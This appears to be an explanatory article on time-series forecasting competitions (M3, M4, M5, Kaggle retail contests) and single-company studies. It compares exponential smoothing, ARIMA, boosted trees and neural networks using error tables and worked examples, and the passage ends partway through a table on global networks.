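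The M competitions, named after the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, are the best known of these contests. The first, in 1982, used 1,001 time series. According to the University of Nicosia's *M1 competition*, the organisers concluded that complex methods do not necessarily forecast better than simple ones, that the ranking of methods depends on the error measure, and that averaging forecasts from several methods usually works better than using one method. M3 and M4 tested these conclusions on more data and more methods.

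### M3

M3, whose results appeared in 2000, had 3,003 series. The International Institute of Forecasters lists 1,428 monthly, 756 quarterly and 645 yearly series, plus 174 others, from company and industry figures to macroeconomic and population data. The organisers wanted more neural-network researchers to take part than before, and the 24 methods included an automated neural network alongside commercial forecasting programs and classical models. Rob J Hyndman later recomputed some of the scores from the original forecasts:

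| Method | Published sMAPE | Percentage error (MAPE) | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 13.01 | 17.42 | 1.39 |
| ForecastPro (commercial) | 13.19 | 18.00 | 1.47 |
| ForecastX (commercial) | 13.49 | 17.35 | 1.42 |
| ForecastPro, restricted to ARIMA | 14.01 | 19.13 | 1.54 |
| Autobox (commercial), best of three entries | 14.41 | 18.23 | 1.51 |

Theta, a simple method, had the lowest sMAPE. Its lead over ForecastPro was small, and ForecastX was slightly better on the ordinary percentage error. But no sophisticated method was clearly better than Theta, and automatic ARIMA modelling was a full point worse. The organisers concluded, as they had in 1982, that complexity did not improve accuracy. Averaging forecasts did improve it. When Hyndman took the mean of an exponential smoothing forecast and an automatic ARIMA forecast, the recomputed sMAPE was 12.77, against 13.07 and 13.57 for the two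 models alone and 12.76 for Theta.

*The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020) reports that the simple Theta method had an sMAPE 1.31 points lower than simple exponential smoothing and 2.46 points lower than Naive2, which removes any seasonal pattern, repeats the last value and puts the pattern back. Theta's sMAPE was therefore about 16% lower than Naive2's. In a later contest on 111 of the monthly M3 series, only one neural network beat exponential smoothing with a damped trend on sMAPE, according to *Advances in forecasting with neural networks*.

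### M4

M4 ran from 1 January to 31 May 2018 and had 100,000 series, 95% of them monthly, quarterly or yearly. Entrants forecast 6 steps ahead for yearly series, 18 for monthly and 48 for hourly. They received each series as a list of numbers with only a broad label such as "finance" or "industry". The series had no start dates, so entrants could not tell which monthly value was a December. The University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions* reports that 248 individuals and teams entered, of whom 50 submitted complete forecasts.

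The organisers ranked entries by the overall weighted average (OWA), which compares a method's two errors with those of Naive2:

$$\text{OWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE}_{\text{Naive2}}} + \frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_{\text{Naive2}}}\right)$$

Naive2 itself scores 1. Comb, a harder benchmark to beat, was the simple average of three exponential smoothing forecasts: one with no trend, one with a linear trend and one with a damped trend.

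Six entries used only machine learning, and none of them beat Comb and only one beat Naive2. Of the 17 most accurate methods, 12 were combinations of mostly statistical forecasts. The winning entry, by Slawek Smyl of Uber, had an sMAPE 9.4% lower than Comb's (roughly 11.4 against 12.6). All of the top six were more than 5% better than Comb, including the runner-up, from a team led by Pablo Montero-Manso. The top two entries also had remarkably accurate 95% prediction intervals, which forecasters usually make too narrow.

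Makridakis and Petropoulos took the result as proof that complex methods could be far more accurate than simple ones, and wrote of a "forecasting spring" after a long winter. Their comparison with M3 exaggerates the change, because they print M3's gaps in sMAPE points as if they were percentages. Smyl's OWA of 0.821 is 18% below Naive2's, not much more than Theta's 16% margin in M3, although the data and the measures differ. Unlike in M3, a complicated method achieved this. Sixteen methods beat Comb, but most of the leading ones averaged classical models. The organisers later wrote, in a passage quoted in *A Survey of Deep Learning and Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024), that only two sophisticated methods in M4 had beaten simple statistical ones.

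### The winning hybrid

Smyl had already tried neural networks on the M3 data. They beat classical models on the yearly series but not on the monthly ones, where Smyl removed the seasonal pattern before training. *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks* (Smyl, 2020) attributes the difficulty to the separate seasonal adjustment, which is likely to be least reliable near the end of the series, the part that matters most for the forecast, and is not designed to help a network. Smyl's M4 entry instead made the adjustment part of the network's training.

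For a series with one seasonal cycle of $K$ steps, the model tracks a level $l_t$ and seasonal factors $s_t$:

$$\begin{aligned}
l_t &= \alpha\,\frac{y_t}{s_t} + (1-\alpha)\,l_{t-1}\\
s_{t+K} &= \beta\,\frac{y_t}{l_t} + (1-\beta)\,s_t
\end{aligned}$$

This is exponential smoothing with percentage seasonality and no slope. The trend is left to the network, since Smyl saw no reason why it should be a straight line. The network receives a window of recent values, each divided by the latest level and by its own seasonal factor, and then converted to a logarithm. It outputs a number $r_h$ for each step ahead, and the forecast is

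$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = l_t \, s_{t+h}\, e^{r_h}$$

For example, suppose a quarterly series has a level of 200, and its latest value is 171 in a quarter with a seasonal factor of 0.9. Dividing 171 by 200 × 0.9 gives 0.95, and the network receives the logarithm of this ratio, about −0.05. If it outputs 0.03 for the next quarter, whose seasonal factor is 1.2, the forecast is 200 × 1.2 × $e^{0.03}$, or about 247. A series with the same shape but values in the millions would produce the same inputs, so the network can learn from both.

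Each quarterly series has six parameters of its own (two smoothing coefficients and four starting seasonal factors), which are trained together with network weights shared across many series. The model is therefore part local and part global. Smyl, Ranganathan and Pasqua (2018) say in *M4 Forecasting Competition* that networks trained across many series tend to average their responses too much, and that the local part was meant to correct this.

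The network is a stack of two to four LSTM (long short-term memory) layers, which are recurrent layers designed to retain information over many steps. Some layers take their state from several steps back instead of from the previous step. In the monthly model, the four layers take their state from 1, 3, 6 and 12 months back. In Smyl's tests, ordinary LSTM layers did slightly worse, and networks without recurrence would have done worse still.

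Smyl also added a penalty for a jagged level, because a smooth level made the network fit the trend instead of spurious seasonal patterns, and thought the entry might not have won without this penalty. The published forecast averaged six to nine training runs, and each run's forecast averaged those from its last four or five passes through the data. Smyl chose the settings by holding out the end of each series and forecasting it, and used different designs for series of different frequencies.

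The hybrid did well on monthly, quarterly and yearly series but poorly on daily and weekly ones, partly because Smyl concentrated on the first three groups, which made up 95% of the data. Later work showed that the smoothing coefficients were also changing too slowly during training. Tripling their learning rate brought the daily and weekly forecasts up to the level of the best benchmarks.

### The runner-up

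Montero-Manso's team used boosted trees to set the weights in a weighted average of statistical forecasts, not to predict the series directly (Montero-Manso, 2018, *Methodology*). Each row of the trees' input data describes a whole series instead of a time step, using features computed from its values, like the strength of its trend or seasonality.

Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2020) described the method's two phases in *FFORMA*. In the first, they hid the end of each training series, forecast it with every method in the pool, and trained the trees to output weights that minimized the combined forecast's error. In the second, the trees took the features of a new series and output its weights. If three methods forecast 110, 120 and 100, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the combined forecast is 66 + 36 + 10 = 112.

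An equal average, such as Comb, gives each method the same weight on every series. The trees can use thousands of other series to learn where a method tends to fail, such as on strongly seasonal data, and give it less weight there. The underlying forecasts still come mostly from small models, each fitted to one series, so the trees cannot produce an extreme forecast of their own. Because the weights sum to one, the combined forecast always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts in the pool.

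### Was the winner a deep-learning model?

The organisers had expected machine learning to do badly. In an earlier study of 1,045 monthly M3 series, they had found ten machine-learning methods less accurate than eight statistical ones, and they took the failure of the six pure machine-learning entries in M4 as support for that finding. Critics replied that neither test had given modern networks a fair chance. In *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022) answered that when they ran the earlier study in 2017, deep-learning forecasting was at an early stage and had no mature public software. They added that M4 could not assess deep learning because no entrant had used a deep-learning forecasting model. They class Smyl's entry as a hybrid of statistical and machine-learning elements.

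*Forecasting with trees*, by Januschowski and colleagues at Amazon, instead calls the same entry a "deep learning hybrid" and says that the winners of both M4 tracks, point forecasts and prediction intervals, relied heavily on deep learning. In an earlier paper on classifying methods, Januschowski and colleagues object to the categories themselves. They argue that the organisers seem to use "statistical" to mean exponential smoothing and ARIMA, and "machine learning" to mean either neural networks and random forests or everything else. Readers can therefore learn little about why a method failed from a sentence such as "machine learning is less accurate".

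The division between local and global models fits the M4 results better than the division between statistical and machine-learning methods. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the whole field, the machine-learning methods that treated each series independently did badly against the statistical benchmarks, while the top two entries both learned across series. A single series gives a network very little data to train on, so the pure machine-learning entries could fail in a contest that a network helped to win.

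The organisers still have a point, because Smyl's network receives only series that exponential smoothing has already rescaled and seasonally adjusted. Oreshkin and colleagues, who built the purely neural N-BEATS, wrote that Smyl's model relied heavily on a time-series engine and was hand-crafted for each horizon, which made it hard to apply to other datasets. M4 was therefore not a win for neural networks working alone. But a stack of up to four recurrent layers is a deep network by any ordinary definition, so the statement that nobody used deep learning holds only if hybrids do not count.

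By 2020 the two sides mostly agreed about the labels. Makridakis and Petropoulos themselves called the split between statistics and machine learning an "artificial distinction" that had no reason to continue. It was still unclear how much of Smyl's win came from exponential smoothing and how much from the network. Januschowski and colleagues proposed removing each part in turn to find out. They also ran DeepAR, which has no smoothing equations, on the M4 data at its default settings, and its OWA was 0.837 against Smyl's 0.821. That suggests the smoothing was not essential for a good result, but they ran DeepAR after the competition, when the actual values were public.

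### Limits of the design

Competitions test accuracy on unseen data, which is valuable in a field where researchers reuse the same test sets for years. Before M4, Hyndman complained in *M4 Forecasting Competition* that the M3 data had been "done to death". Hyndman also regretted that M4 would apparently have no leaderboard, since repeated feedback during a contest tends to produce much better forecasts. But entrants can also use feedback to gradually fit their models to the test set, and Hyndman objected to Autobox's three entries in M3 for this reason.

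M4 is much weaker evidence about whole families of models. SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020) reports that only eight of the 49 competitors, including the top two, used any machine learning. The other six entries were weak, and they cannot show how well experts could have done with a pure network. Effort also varied widely. One participant told the organisers about running five home computers almost constantly for four and a half months to choose a method. It is often impossible to check what made the difference, because only 17 of the top 50 methods came with information about how they worked (Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues, 2022, *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners*).

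The choice of series also favoured some methods. M4's series came from many sources and were largely unrelated, so a global model could learn general patterns of trend and seasonality but not, for instance, that two products sell together. The data included no prices, holidays or other covariates, which removed one of the main advantages of boosted trees and networks over exponential smoothing. The organisers also excluded intermittent series. Bojer and Meldgaard compared M4 with six forecasting contests on Kaggle, a website where companies post prediction problems for prize money, and found that in four of the six, more than 98% of the series had some zeros. Practitioners criticised M4 for its lack of covariates and its small share of weekly, daily and hourly data, and the organisers accepted both criticisms. For M5 they chose daily sales from a single retailer, with covariates and many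 intermittent series.

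## Retail demand: the M5 competition and company studies

M5 ran on Kaggle from March to June 2020, and its entrants forecast daily sales at Walmart. Four of the top five entries, including the winner, used boosted trees. But one of those four also relied on a neural network, and the third-place entry was purely neural. About 94% of the winner's advantage over exponential smoothing came from its forecasts of sales totals, such as those for stores and departments, and very little from those for single products.

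### The data

Walmart supplied daily unit sales, starting in January 2011, for 3,049 food, household and hobby products in ten stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin. Each product in each store is a separate series, for a total of 30,490. The organisers also summed these series in eleven ways, for example by product across all stores, by department within each store, or into one grand total (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). Including the original series, there are 12 levels of aggregation and 42,840 series. Entrants submitted forecasts only for the 30,490 product-store series, and the organisers summed these to get forecasts for the other levels.

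Most product-store series are intermittent, meaning they contain many zeros. Nasios and Vogklis (2023), whose team finished 21st, report in *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* that about 68% of the daily values are zero. The totals at higher levels are much smoother, and trend and seasonality dominate them.

Entrants in M5, unlike those in M4, received covariates: each product's weekly price in each store, a calendar of holidays and sporting events, and the days each state's stores accepted payments from SNAP, the federal food-assistance programme.

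For most of the contest, teams forecast sales for 28 hidden days and saw their scores on a live leaderboard. The organisers then released those sales, and teams forecast the next 28 days, from 23 May to 19 June 2016, without feedback. The final ranking is based only on this second four-week period.

### The error measure

M5 scored each series with the root mean squared scaled error:

$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H\,S}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(y_{T+h}-\hat{y}_{T+h}\big)^2}, \qquad S = \frac{(y_2-y_1)^2 + \dots + (y_T-y_{T-1})^2}{T-1}$$

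Like MASE, the M5's error measure, RMSSE, compares a forecast's errors with those of a naive forecast in the training data, but it squares the errors because the organisers wanted forecasts of average rather than median sales. The scale factor $S$ covers only the days from a product's first sale onwards, because many products went on sale years after the data began.

Suppose a product sold 2, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 3 units in the six days after its launch. The daily changes are −2, 0, 1, −1 and 3, and the average of their squares is 3. The product then sells 0, 0, 3 and 0 units over a four-day test. A constant forecast of 0.75 has an average squared error of 1.69 and an RMSSE of 0.75. A constant forecast of zero has a higher RMSSE (0.87) but a lower average absolute error (0.75 against 1.125).

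The final score is a weighted sum over all the series, the weighted RMSSE:

$$\text{WRMSSE} = \sum_{i=1}^{42{,}840} w_i\,\text{RMSSE}_i$$

The weight $w_i$ depends on the series' dollar sales in the last 28 days of training data, so a bestseller counts for more than a product that rarely sells. Each of the 12 levels has the same total weight. The grand total, a single series, therefore counts for as much as all 30,490 product-store series together. The top nine levels have only 154 series but account for 75% of the total weight.

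### Results

The winner scored 0.520, which is 22.4% below the best of the organisers' 24 benchmarks. That benchmark fits an automatically chosen exponential smoothing model to each product-store series and adds up the forecasts to predict higher-level totals. Only five teams beat it by more than 20%.

| Forecast | WRMSSE |
|---|---|
| Winning entry (LightGBM) | 0.520 |
| Third-placed entry (neural networks) | 0.536 |
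| Exponential smoothing per product and store, summed upwards | 0.671 |
| Exponential smoothing of the grand total with two covariates, split downwards | 0.679 |
| ARIMA of the grand total with two covariates, split downwards | 0.691 |
| Seasonal naive (same weekday last week) | 0.847 |
| ARIMA per product and store, summed upwards | 0.908 |
| Croston's method | 0.957 |
| Small neural network, one for all series | 0.961 |
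| Random forest, one per series | 1.010 |
| Random forest, one for all series | 1.065 |
| Naive | 1.752 |

Croston's method is the standard classical technique for intermittent demand. It separately smooths the size of non-zero sales and the gap between them, then divides the smoothed size by the smoothed gap, so a product that sells 3 units every 4 days gets a forecast of 0.75 a day. Its forecasts have no weekly pattern, which made them much less accurate on the totals.

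The organisers' machine-learning benchmarks, small neural networks and random forests, did worse than repeating last week's sales, even when one model was trained on all the series. A random forest averages many trees grown on random samples of the data. Both kinds of model learned from windows of 14 past days, without prices or calendar information. Using trees or a global model was therefore not enough to do well in M5.

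Of the 5,507 teams in the M5 competition, 415 (7.5%) beat the exponential smoothing benchmark, and more than half failed to beat the naive forecast. Some teams did not choose their best submission for the final evaluation. If every team had, 672 would have beaten exponential smoothing.

### The top five entries

YeonJun Im, an undergraduate in South Korea with little forecasting experience, won the M5 competition with an average of LightGBM models. According to Wellens, Udenio and Boute in *Transfer learning for hierarchical forecasting*, Im adapted another Kaggle user's notebook, shared during the contest, which trains one model per store. Im trained models for each store (10), each category within a store (30) and each department within a store (70), with a recursive and a non-recursive version of each, for a total of 220. The forecast for each series is the plain average of the six models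 that cover it.

The inputs included past sales, prices, events and labels for the product and store. Im trained the models with the Tweedie loss, which suits data with many zeros and a few large values, and tested them on the last four 28-day periods before the deadline. The recursive models were more accurate on average but less stable from period to period, so Im kept both kinds.

Matthias Anderer came second with a score of 0.528 by combining LightGBM with a neural network, N-BEATS. The LightGBM models, one per store, predicted product sales from prices and the calendar, without using past sales. N-BEATS used only past sales to forecast the five highest levels of aggregation. Anderer used the N-BEATS forecasts to set five different multipliers that adjusted the tree forecasts to the overall trend, which trees extrapolate poorly. The final forecast was the average of the five adjusted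 versions.

The third-placed entry, by Yunho Jeon and Sihyeon Seong, averaged the forecasts of 43 recurrent networks and used no trees. The networks were built on the DeepAR approach, with about 100 inputs similar to Im's, and were snapshots from the training of 12 models. Jeon and Seong chose them by their accuracy on the last fourteen 28-day periods, a much longer check than Im's. They also changed the training so that the networks learned from their own sampled predictions instead of actual past sales, which matches the conditions of a recursive forecast.

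Masanori Miyahara came fourth with 40 LightGBM models, one for each combination of store and forecast week. None of them used its own forecasts as inputs. Alan Lahoud, who came fifth, trained seven models, one per department, and ran them recursively. He then rescaled the forecasts so that each department's average sales in each store matched those of the previous 28 days. The third, fourth and fifth entries all scored 0.536 after rounding.

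The best neural entry was therefore only 3% behind the best tree entry, a small gap for a single test window. Trees were more common near the top, and almost all of the 17 top-50 methods that came with descriptions used LightGBM. Wellens and colleagues write that 45 of the top 50 trained LightGBM models on groups of series, which is hard to reconcile with only 17 methods having descriptions. They also attribute LightGBM's popularity largely to the shared notebook, so the many tree entries near the top are not independent evidence that trees work best.

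Nasios and Vogklis trained both kinds of model on the M5 data and published their scores on three validation periods of 28 days:

| Model | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, one per store | 0.474 | 0.641 | 0.652 | 0.589 |
| LightGBM, one for all stores | 0.470 | 0.671 | 0.661 | 0.602 |
| Networks trained on squared error | 0.715 | 0.577 | 0.746 | 0.679 |
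| Network trained on the Tweedie loss | 0.687 | 0.631 | 0.681 | 0.667 |
| Weighted blend of all four | 0.531 | 0.519 | 0.598 | 0.549 |

The trees were better on average, but their lead comes almost entirely from the first period. The training days the paper lists for that period overlap the test days, which may be a misprint. Over the other two periods, the four models average between 0.647 and 0.666, and neither family has a clear advantage. The blend beat every individual model in both of those periods, even though the trees had three-quarters of the weight on most days, so the networks evidently made different mistakes from the trees.

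### Totals and single products

The overall score hides a large difference between levels. The last column gives the winner's improvement over exponential smoothing.

| Level | Series | Seasonal naive | Exponential smoothing | Winner (trees) | Third place (networks) | Winner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand total | 1 | 0.560 | 0.426 | 0.199 | 0.236 | 53% |
| State | 3 | 0.673 | 0.514 | 0.310 | 0.319 | 40% |
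| Store | 10 | 0.718 | 0.580 | 0.400 | 0.421 | 31% |
| Category | 3 | 0.623 | 0.478 | 0.277 | 0.308 | 42% |
| Department | 7 | 0.708 | 0.557 | 0.365 | 0.397 | 34% |
| State and category | 9 | 0.760 | 0.577 | 0.390 | 0.405 | 32% |
| State and department | 21 | 0.829 | 0.654 | 0.474 | 0.496 | 28% |
| Store and category | 30 | 0.801 | 0.643 | 0.480 | 0.505 | 25% |
| Store and department | 70 | 0.888 | 0.728 | 0.573 | 0.600 | 21% |
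| Product | 3,049 | 1.223 | 1.012 | 0.966 | 0.950 | 5% |
| Product and state | 9,147 | 1.205 | 0.969 | 0.929 | 0.917 | 4% |
| Product and store | 30,490 | 1.176 | 0.915 | 0.884 | 0.875 | 3% |

The other leading teams showed the same pattern. Across the top 50, the average gain over exponential smoothing was about 40% for the grand total, 23% at the department, state-category and state-department levels, and 3% at the three product levels. Some of the 50 did worse than exponential smoothing on products, including the runner-up, whose error at the product level was 1.023 against 1.012.

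On individual products, the third-place neural networks were slightly more accurate than the winning trees at all three levels. The trees won overall because they forecast the totals more accurately. For a single product in a single store, the choice of method made little difference. Even the organisers' small neural networks, which did badly overall, were within 7% of the winner at that level.

Adding up thousands of forecasts cancels much of their random error but not the error they share. Suppose the forecasts for 10,000 products each miss by about 2 units at random, and a holiday also makes every one of them 0.1 units too low. In the total, the random misses leave an error of about 200 units, while the holiday errors add up to 1,000. A model that corrects the holiday error therefore greatly improves the forecast of the total but barely improves the forecasts for single products.

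The benchmarks support this explanation. Makridakis and colleagues ran exponential smoothing on the grand total with and without two covariates, one for special events and one for the number of states accepting SNAP payments that day. The covariates cut the error by 25.5% for the grand total and 2.7% at the store-department level, but made almost no difference for products. Including a weekly pattern in exponential smoothing reduced the error even more overall, by 31%, but by only 2% at the product-store level.

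Chance also had more influence at the upper levels because they contain so few series. The most accurate forecast of the grand total came from a team that finished 28th. The organisers calculated that an equally weighted average of five entries, each the best at one or more levels, would have scored 0.510, 2% better than the winner. This average combined tree-based and neural forecasts and beat the winner at every level, although the organisers could identify the five entries only after the contest.

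### Two readings of M5

The organisers concluded that machine learning had become mainstream in retail forecasting. They described M5 as the first M competition in which all the leading methods were "pure" machine learning and significantly better than every statistical benchmark. They attributed these results to learning across related series, using covariates, averaging several models and validating carefully. They also noted that the winner had needed little forecasting knowledge, and wondered whether forecasting experience would become less valuable.

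In *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition* (2021), Kolassa, a forecaster at the software company SAP, argued that the organisers had underrated the simple methods. Only 7.5% of teams beat exponential smoothing, and Kolassa suggested that one could "provocatively" take that share as the prior chance of beating it. Even the winner had a lower squared error than exponential smoothing on only 58.5% of the series, and exponential smoothing beat all five top entries on 19.3% of them. Kolassa advised companies tempted to invest heavily in data scientists to compare their forecasts with a cheap benchmark first.

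The 7.5% reflects the entrants more than the methods. More than half the teams forecast less accurately than the naive method, which suggests that many submissions were unfinished. Kolassa accepts that participants may have lost interest, but argues that, if so, beating exponential smoothing evidently takes more work than assembling a machine-learning program.

The 58.5% is harder to dismiss, because it concerns a carefully built model. However, it weights a bestseller and a product that sells twice a month equally, whereas the winner had tuned the models for a score weighted by sales value. When the organisers ranked the top 50 and the benchmark by their average rank over all series, the winner fell to 13th. Nine of the 50, including the runner-up, ranked below exponential smoothing. The runner-up did poorly partly because Anderer submitted only whole numbers, which are a bad estimate of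 an average of 0.4 units a day.

Neither reading isolates the effect of the model. All five top entries used covariates, but the best benchmark didn't. The organisers gave covariates only to classical models of the grand total, and no benchmark combined them with a separate model for each product. We therefore can't tell from M5 how close exponential smoothing could have come with the same information. On the other hand, exponential smoothing was identified as the best of 24 benchmarks using the test data. A company choosing in advance might have picked ARIMA for each product, which scored 0.908.

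Kolassa suspects that Walmart's pricing made the contest unusually easy for exponential smoothing. Walmart relies on "everyday low prices" and runs few promotions, whereas most retailers run many, and a model without covariates cannot anticipate promotions. If Kolassa is right, trees and networks should have a larger advantage over exponential smoothing at other retailers.

More accurate forecasts also may not save much money at the product level. If a shop has no stock and can order only in packs of eight, forecasts of four and six units lead to the same order. Of 929 products at a European retailer that Kolassa worked with, only 18% came in single units, and the most common pack held 12.

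The winning method requires more computation by comparison. Wellens and colleagues estimate that it uses 660,000 trees, and calculate that applying it to all of Walmart's roughly 10,500 stores would take 231,000 models, even with only the products in the M5 data. They cut the training time of the method's recursive store-level models by about 25%, with similar accuracy, by fully training a few models and adapting them to similar stores.

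### Other sales contests

The six earlier Kaggle contests that Bojer and Meldgaard reviewed ran from 2014 to 2018, and four of them were in retail. The table compares each winner with the better of the naive and seasonal naive forecasts:

| Contest | Series | Winning method | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart, weekly department sales (2014) | 3,331 | Classical models | 27% |
| Walmart, sales around storms (2015) | 255 | Statistical smoothing and linear regression | 30% |
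| Rossmann, daily store sales (2015) | 1,115 | Boosted trees | 74% |
| Wikipedia, daily page views (2017) | about 145,000 | Recurrent networks | 27% |
| Corporación Favorita, daily product sales (2018) | about 210,000 | Boosted trees and networks | 60% |
| Recruit, daily restaurant visitors (2018) | 821 | Boosted trees and networks | 27% |

In the first Walmart contest, the winner filtered noise out of each department's sales by comparing them across stores, then forecast the cleaned series mainly with exponential smoothing and ARIMA. Just one exponential smoothing model on the cleaned data would have won. The third-place entry averaged the two closest weeks of the previous year, after aligning the holidays and adjusting for growth and warm days, and was only 4% worse than the winner. Data on price markdowns, fuel prices and unemployment added little.

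XGBoost first dominated in the contest run by Rossmann, a drugstore chain. The winner's inputs included average sales by weekday and promotion status, and the number of days before and after each holiday or promotion. A separate linear model corrected for the trend. The best entry built on classical models used ARIMA and exponential smoothing, with XGBoost to predict their remaining errors. It came 26th, and the winner's error was 11% lower than its error. A neural network came third without past sales as inputs, relying on promotions, holidays, the calendar and learned descriptions of each store.

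The task most similar to M5 came from Favorita, an Ecuadorian grocery chain, and required forecasts of daily unit sales by product and store, with promotions and holidays known. The winner averaged trees and networks, and the entries in second and fourth place used only networks. Among the entries whose methods Bojer and Meldgaard could identify, the best one that used only trees came 17th. This is the clearest case in retail where networks did at least as well as trees. The dataset had about seven times as many series as M5 had at its lowest level.

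The Wikipedia and restaurant contests differed in size in the same way. The Wikipedia contest had 145,000 series and no useful covariates, and networks took six of the top eight places. The restaurant contest covered 821 restaurants and included reservations as a covariate, and most of its leading entries relied on boosted trees. The types of network that had done well on Wikipedia and Favorita were about 2% worse than the winner. A Kalman filter, a classical method that updates its estimates with each new value, was only 2.4% behind.

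The two oldest contests are weak evidence that classical models suit Walmart's data, because XGBoost did not exist during the first and was new during the second. The later contests fit Kolassa's argument about promotions better. The M5 winner had 39% less error than the seasonal naive forecast. The winners at Rossmann and Favorita, where promotions were important, had 74% and 60% less, although the three contests used different error measures.

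The companies Flieber, Syrup Tech and SupChains launched the VN1 competition in October 2024. *The cost of ensembling* describes its data as weekly sales of 15,053 products from 46 online sellers, most of them in the United States, who ship from 328 warehouses. The paper compares ten global models, from linear regression to deep networks, trained on both M5 and VN1 with inputs based on the best entries in the two contests. Averaging forecasts consistently improved accuracy, and two or three models were often enough to come close to the best result. A company can therefore get most of the benefit of averaging with far fewer models than the 220 used by the M5 winner.

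### Studies at single companies

A study of one company can use data that firms rarely publish, such as competitors' prices. In *Comparative analysis of modern machine learning models for retail sales forecasting*, Hobor, Brčić and colleagues (2026) compared tree-based models, neural networks and classical models on hygiene products in 446 stores of a retailer in southeastern Europe. The 46,841 daily series cover an average of 727 days, including 492 days with no sales. The researchers had each model forecast daily sales for 26 weeks, then added up the forecasts by week for scoring. The table gives the root mean squared error for models trained separately on each of 27 product groups and for models trained on all the groups together.

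| Model | One model per product group | One model for all groups |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 4.83 | 5.05 |
| LightGBM | 4.85 | 4.95 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 7.77 | 14.06 |
| N-HiTS | 12.76 | 13.74 |
| N-BEATS | 13.63 | 13.74 |

The Temporal Fusion Transformer combines recurrent layers with attention and accepts many covariates. When each product group had its own model, XGBoost's error was 38% lower than the Temporal Fusion Transformer's and 65% lower than N-BEATS's. Forecasting the mean gave an error of 12.02, lower than both N-BEATS and N-HiTS. Exponential smoothing and Theta had much higher errors than all of these, at 26.03 and 27.13.

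These gaps are much larger than in M5, but the test favored the trees. The trees predicted one day at a time, using all the information up to the day before, while the networks predicted all 182 days at once. By the last day, the networks' most recent sales figure was half a year old. A retailer planning 26 weeks ahead would not have the later sales that the trees used, so the tree scores measure one-day-ahead forecasts, not the 26-week forecasts that the study set out to test.

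Hobor and colleagues defend the design as standard practice for each type of model. They say they also ran the networks with a rolling origin and got equal or worse results, but they give no figures. This outcome is surprising, because months of newer sales should normally help a forecaster. If the networks gained nothing from the newer data, poor training or tuning may be the cause. The study tuned its models on a random 10% of the data. N-BEATS and N-HiTS trained on all groups also have identical results on all eight error measures, which suggests a copying error because two different networks are unlikely to match exactly.

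How the study filled gaps in the data also changed the results. When Hobor and colleagues used a neural network to fill in missing values in the training data, LightGBM's error in the separate product groups more than doubled, from 4.85 to 10.76. For models trained on all groups, this cut the transformer's error from 14.06 to 7.13 and raised XGBoost's from 5.05 to 6.11. XGBoost still came first, but by a much smaller margin. It also trained far faster, taking about 15 minutes in total, while the transformer took about 74 hours for each pass through the data.

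Manufacturers' order data differ from retail sales data in that they are monthly and have far fewer values per series. In their master's thesis, *Time-Series Forecasting for Industrial Demand*, Andersson and Persson (2025) forecast commercial vehicle orders up to 12 months ahead, by market, product group and type of power supply. They compared exponential smoothing, ARIMA, XGBoost and LightGBM with five recent neural models, including N-HiTS and the Temporal Fusion Transformer. All the models forecast from the same successive cut-off dates, so the tree ensembles had no extra months of data.

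LightGBM and ARIMA, both with covariates, had the lowest average errors. The neural forecasts matched the shape of the trends and seasonal swings more closely but were less accurate on average. A forecast with a realistic peak can still score worse than a flat line if the peak comes in the wrong month. The test covered one company and one year, 2024, and the ranking varied with the horizon and level of aggregation.

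Online retailers have had more success with neural networks. Hobor and colleagues cite Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando. Researchers at Zalando found that a transformer's error fell predictably with more training data. An online shop serves many customers from a few central warehouses, so its sales of each product are larger and steadier than those of a single store. Hobor and colleagues suggest that their own data were too few and too sparse for neural networks to benefit in the same way.

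## Re-running classical and neural methods on the same series

The M4 and M5 results cannot separate the quality of a model from the skill of the team that used it. Controlled re-runs come closer because one group of researchers runs every method. The group can also change one thing at a time, such as the number of networks or the error that a model minimises in training, and measure the effect. The drawback is that most re-runs use old competition data, whose test values anyone can download.

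### The 2018 study

*Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) compared eight statistical and ten machine-learning methods on 1,045 monthly M3 series, each 81 to 126 months long. Six of the ten machine-learning methods were neural networks, and none used boosted trees.

In the first test, each method forecast the last 18 months of every series one month at a time, using the actual values up to the month before. The best machine-learning method, a small network trained with a Bayesian technique that limits the size of its weights, had an sMAPE of 8.17. Every statistical method except the Naive2 benchmark did better, with scores from 7.12 to 7.32. Eight of the ten machine-learning methods did worse than Naive2 (8.58), and the LSTM came last with 11.67. When the methods had to forecast all 18 months from a single origin, the best network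 scored 12.09 and Theta scored 10.89.

If anything, the way the researchers prepared the data favored the networks. They tried ten methods, such as removing the trend or the seasonal pattern, and chose one based on how accurately a simple network forecast the test months. That network fitted its training data more closely than ARIMA did but forecast less accurately (an error of 8.39 against 7.19), so it had partly learned noise.

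The study's weakness is that it trained each network on a single series. The simple network had up to five lags and eleven hidden units, which meant estimating as many as 78 weights from about a hundred values. A global network would have learned from all 1,045 series. *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting* (2019) tested the effect of series length on 90 series from several fields. Statistical methods were better with little history, but machine learning overtook them as the history grew.

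### Global networks on the same series

In 2022, Makridakis and colleagues returned to the 1,045 series with four kinds of global network from GluonTS, Amazon's forecasting toolkit: a plain feed-forward network, a transformer, DeepAR, and WaveNet, which was originally designed to generate audio. They trained 50 networks of each kind from different random starting weights, then took the median forecast for each kind and for all 200 networks together. Their main classical benchmark was the average of an ARIMA and an ETS forecast.

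| Forecast | Models combined | sMAPE | MASE | Computing time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive2 | 1 | 12.71 | 1.05 | 1 |
| ARIMA | 1 | 11.98 | 0.91 | 44 |
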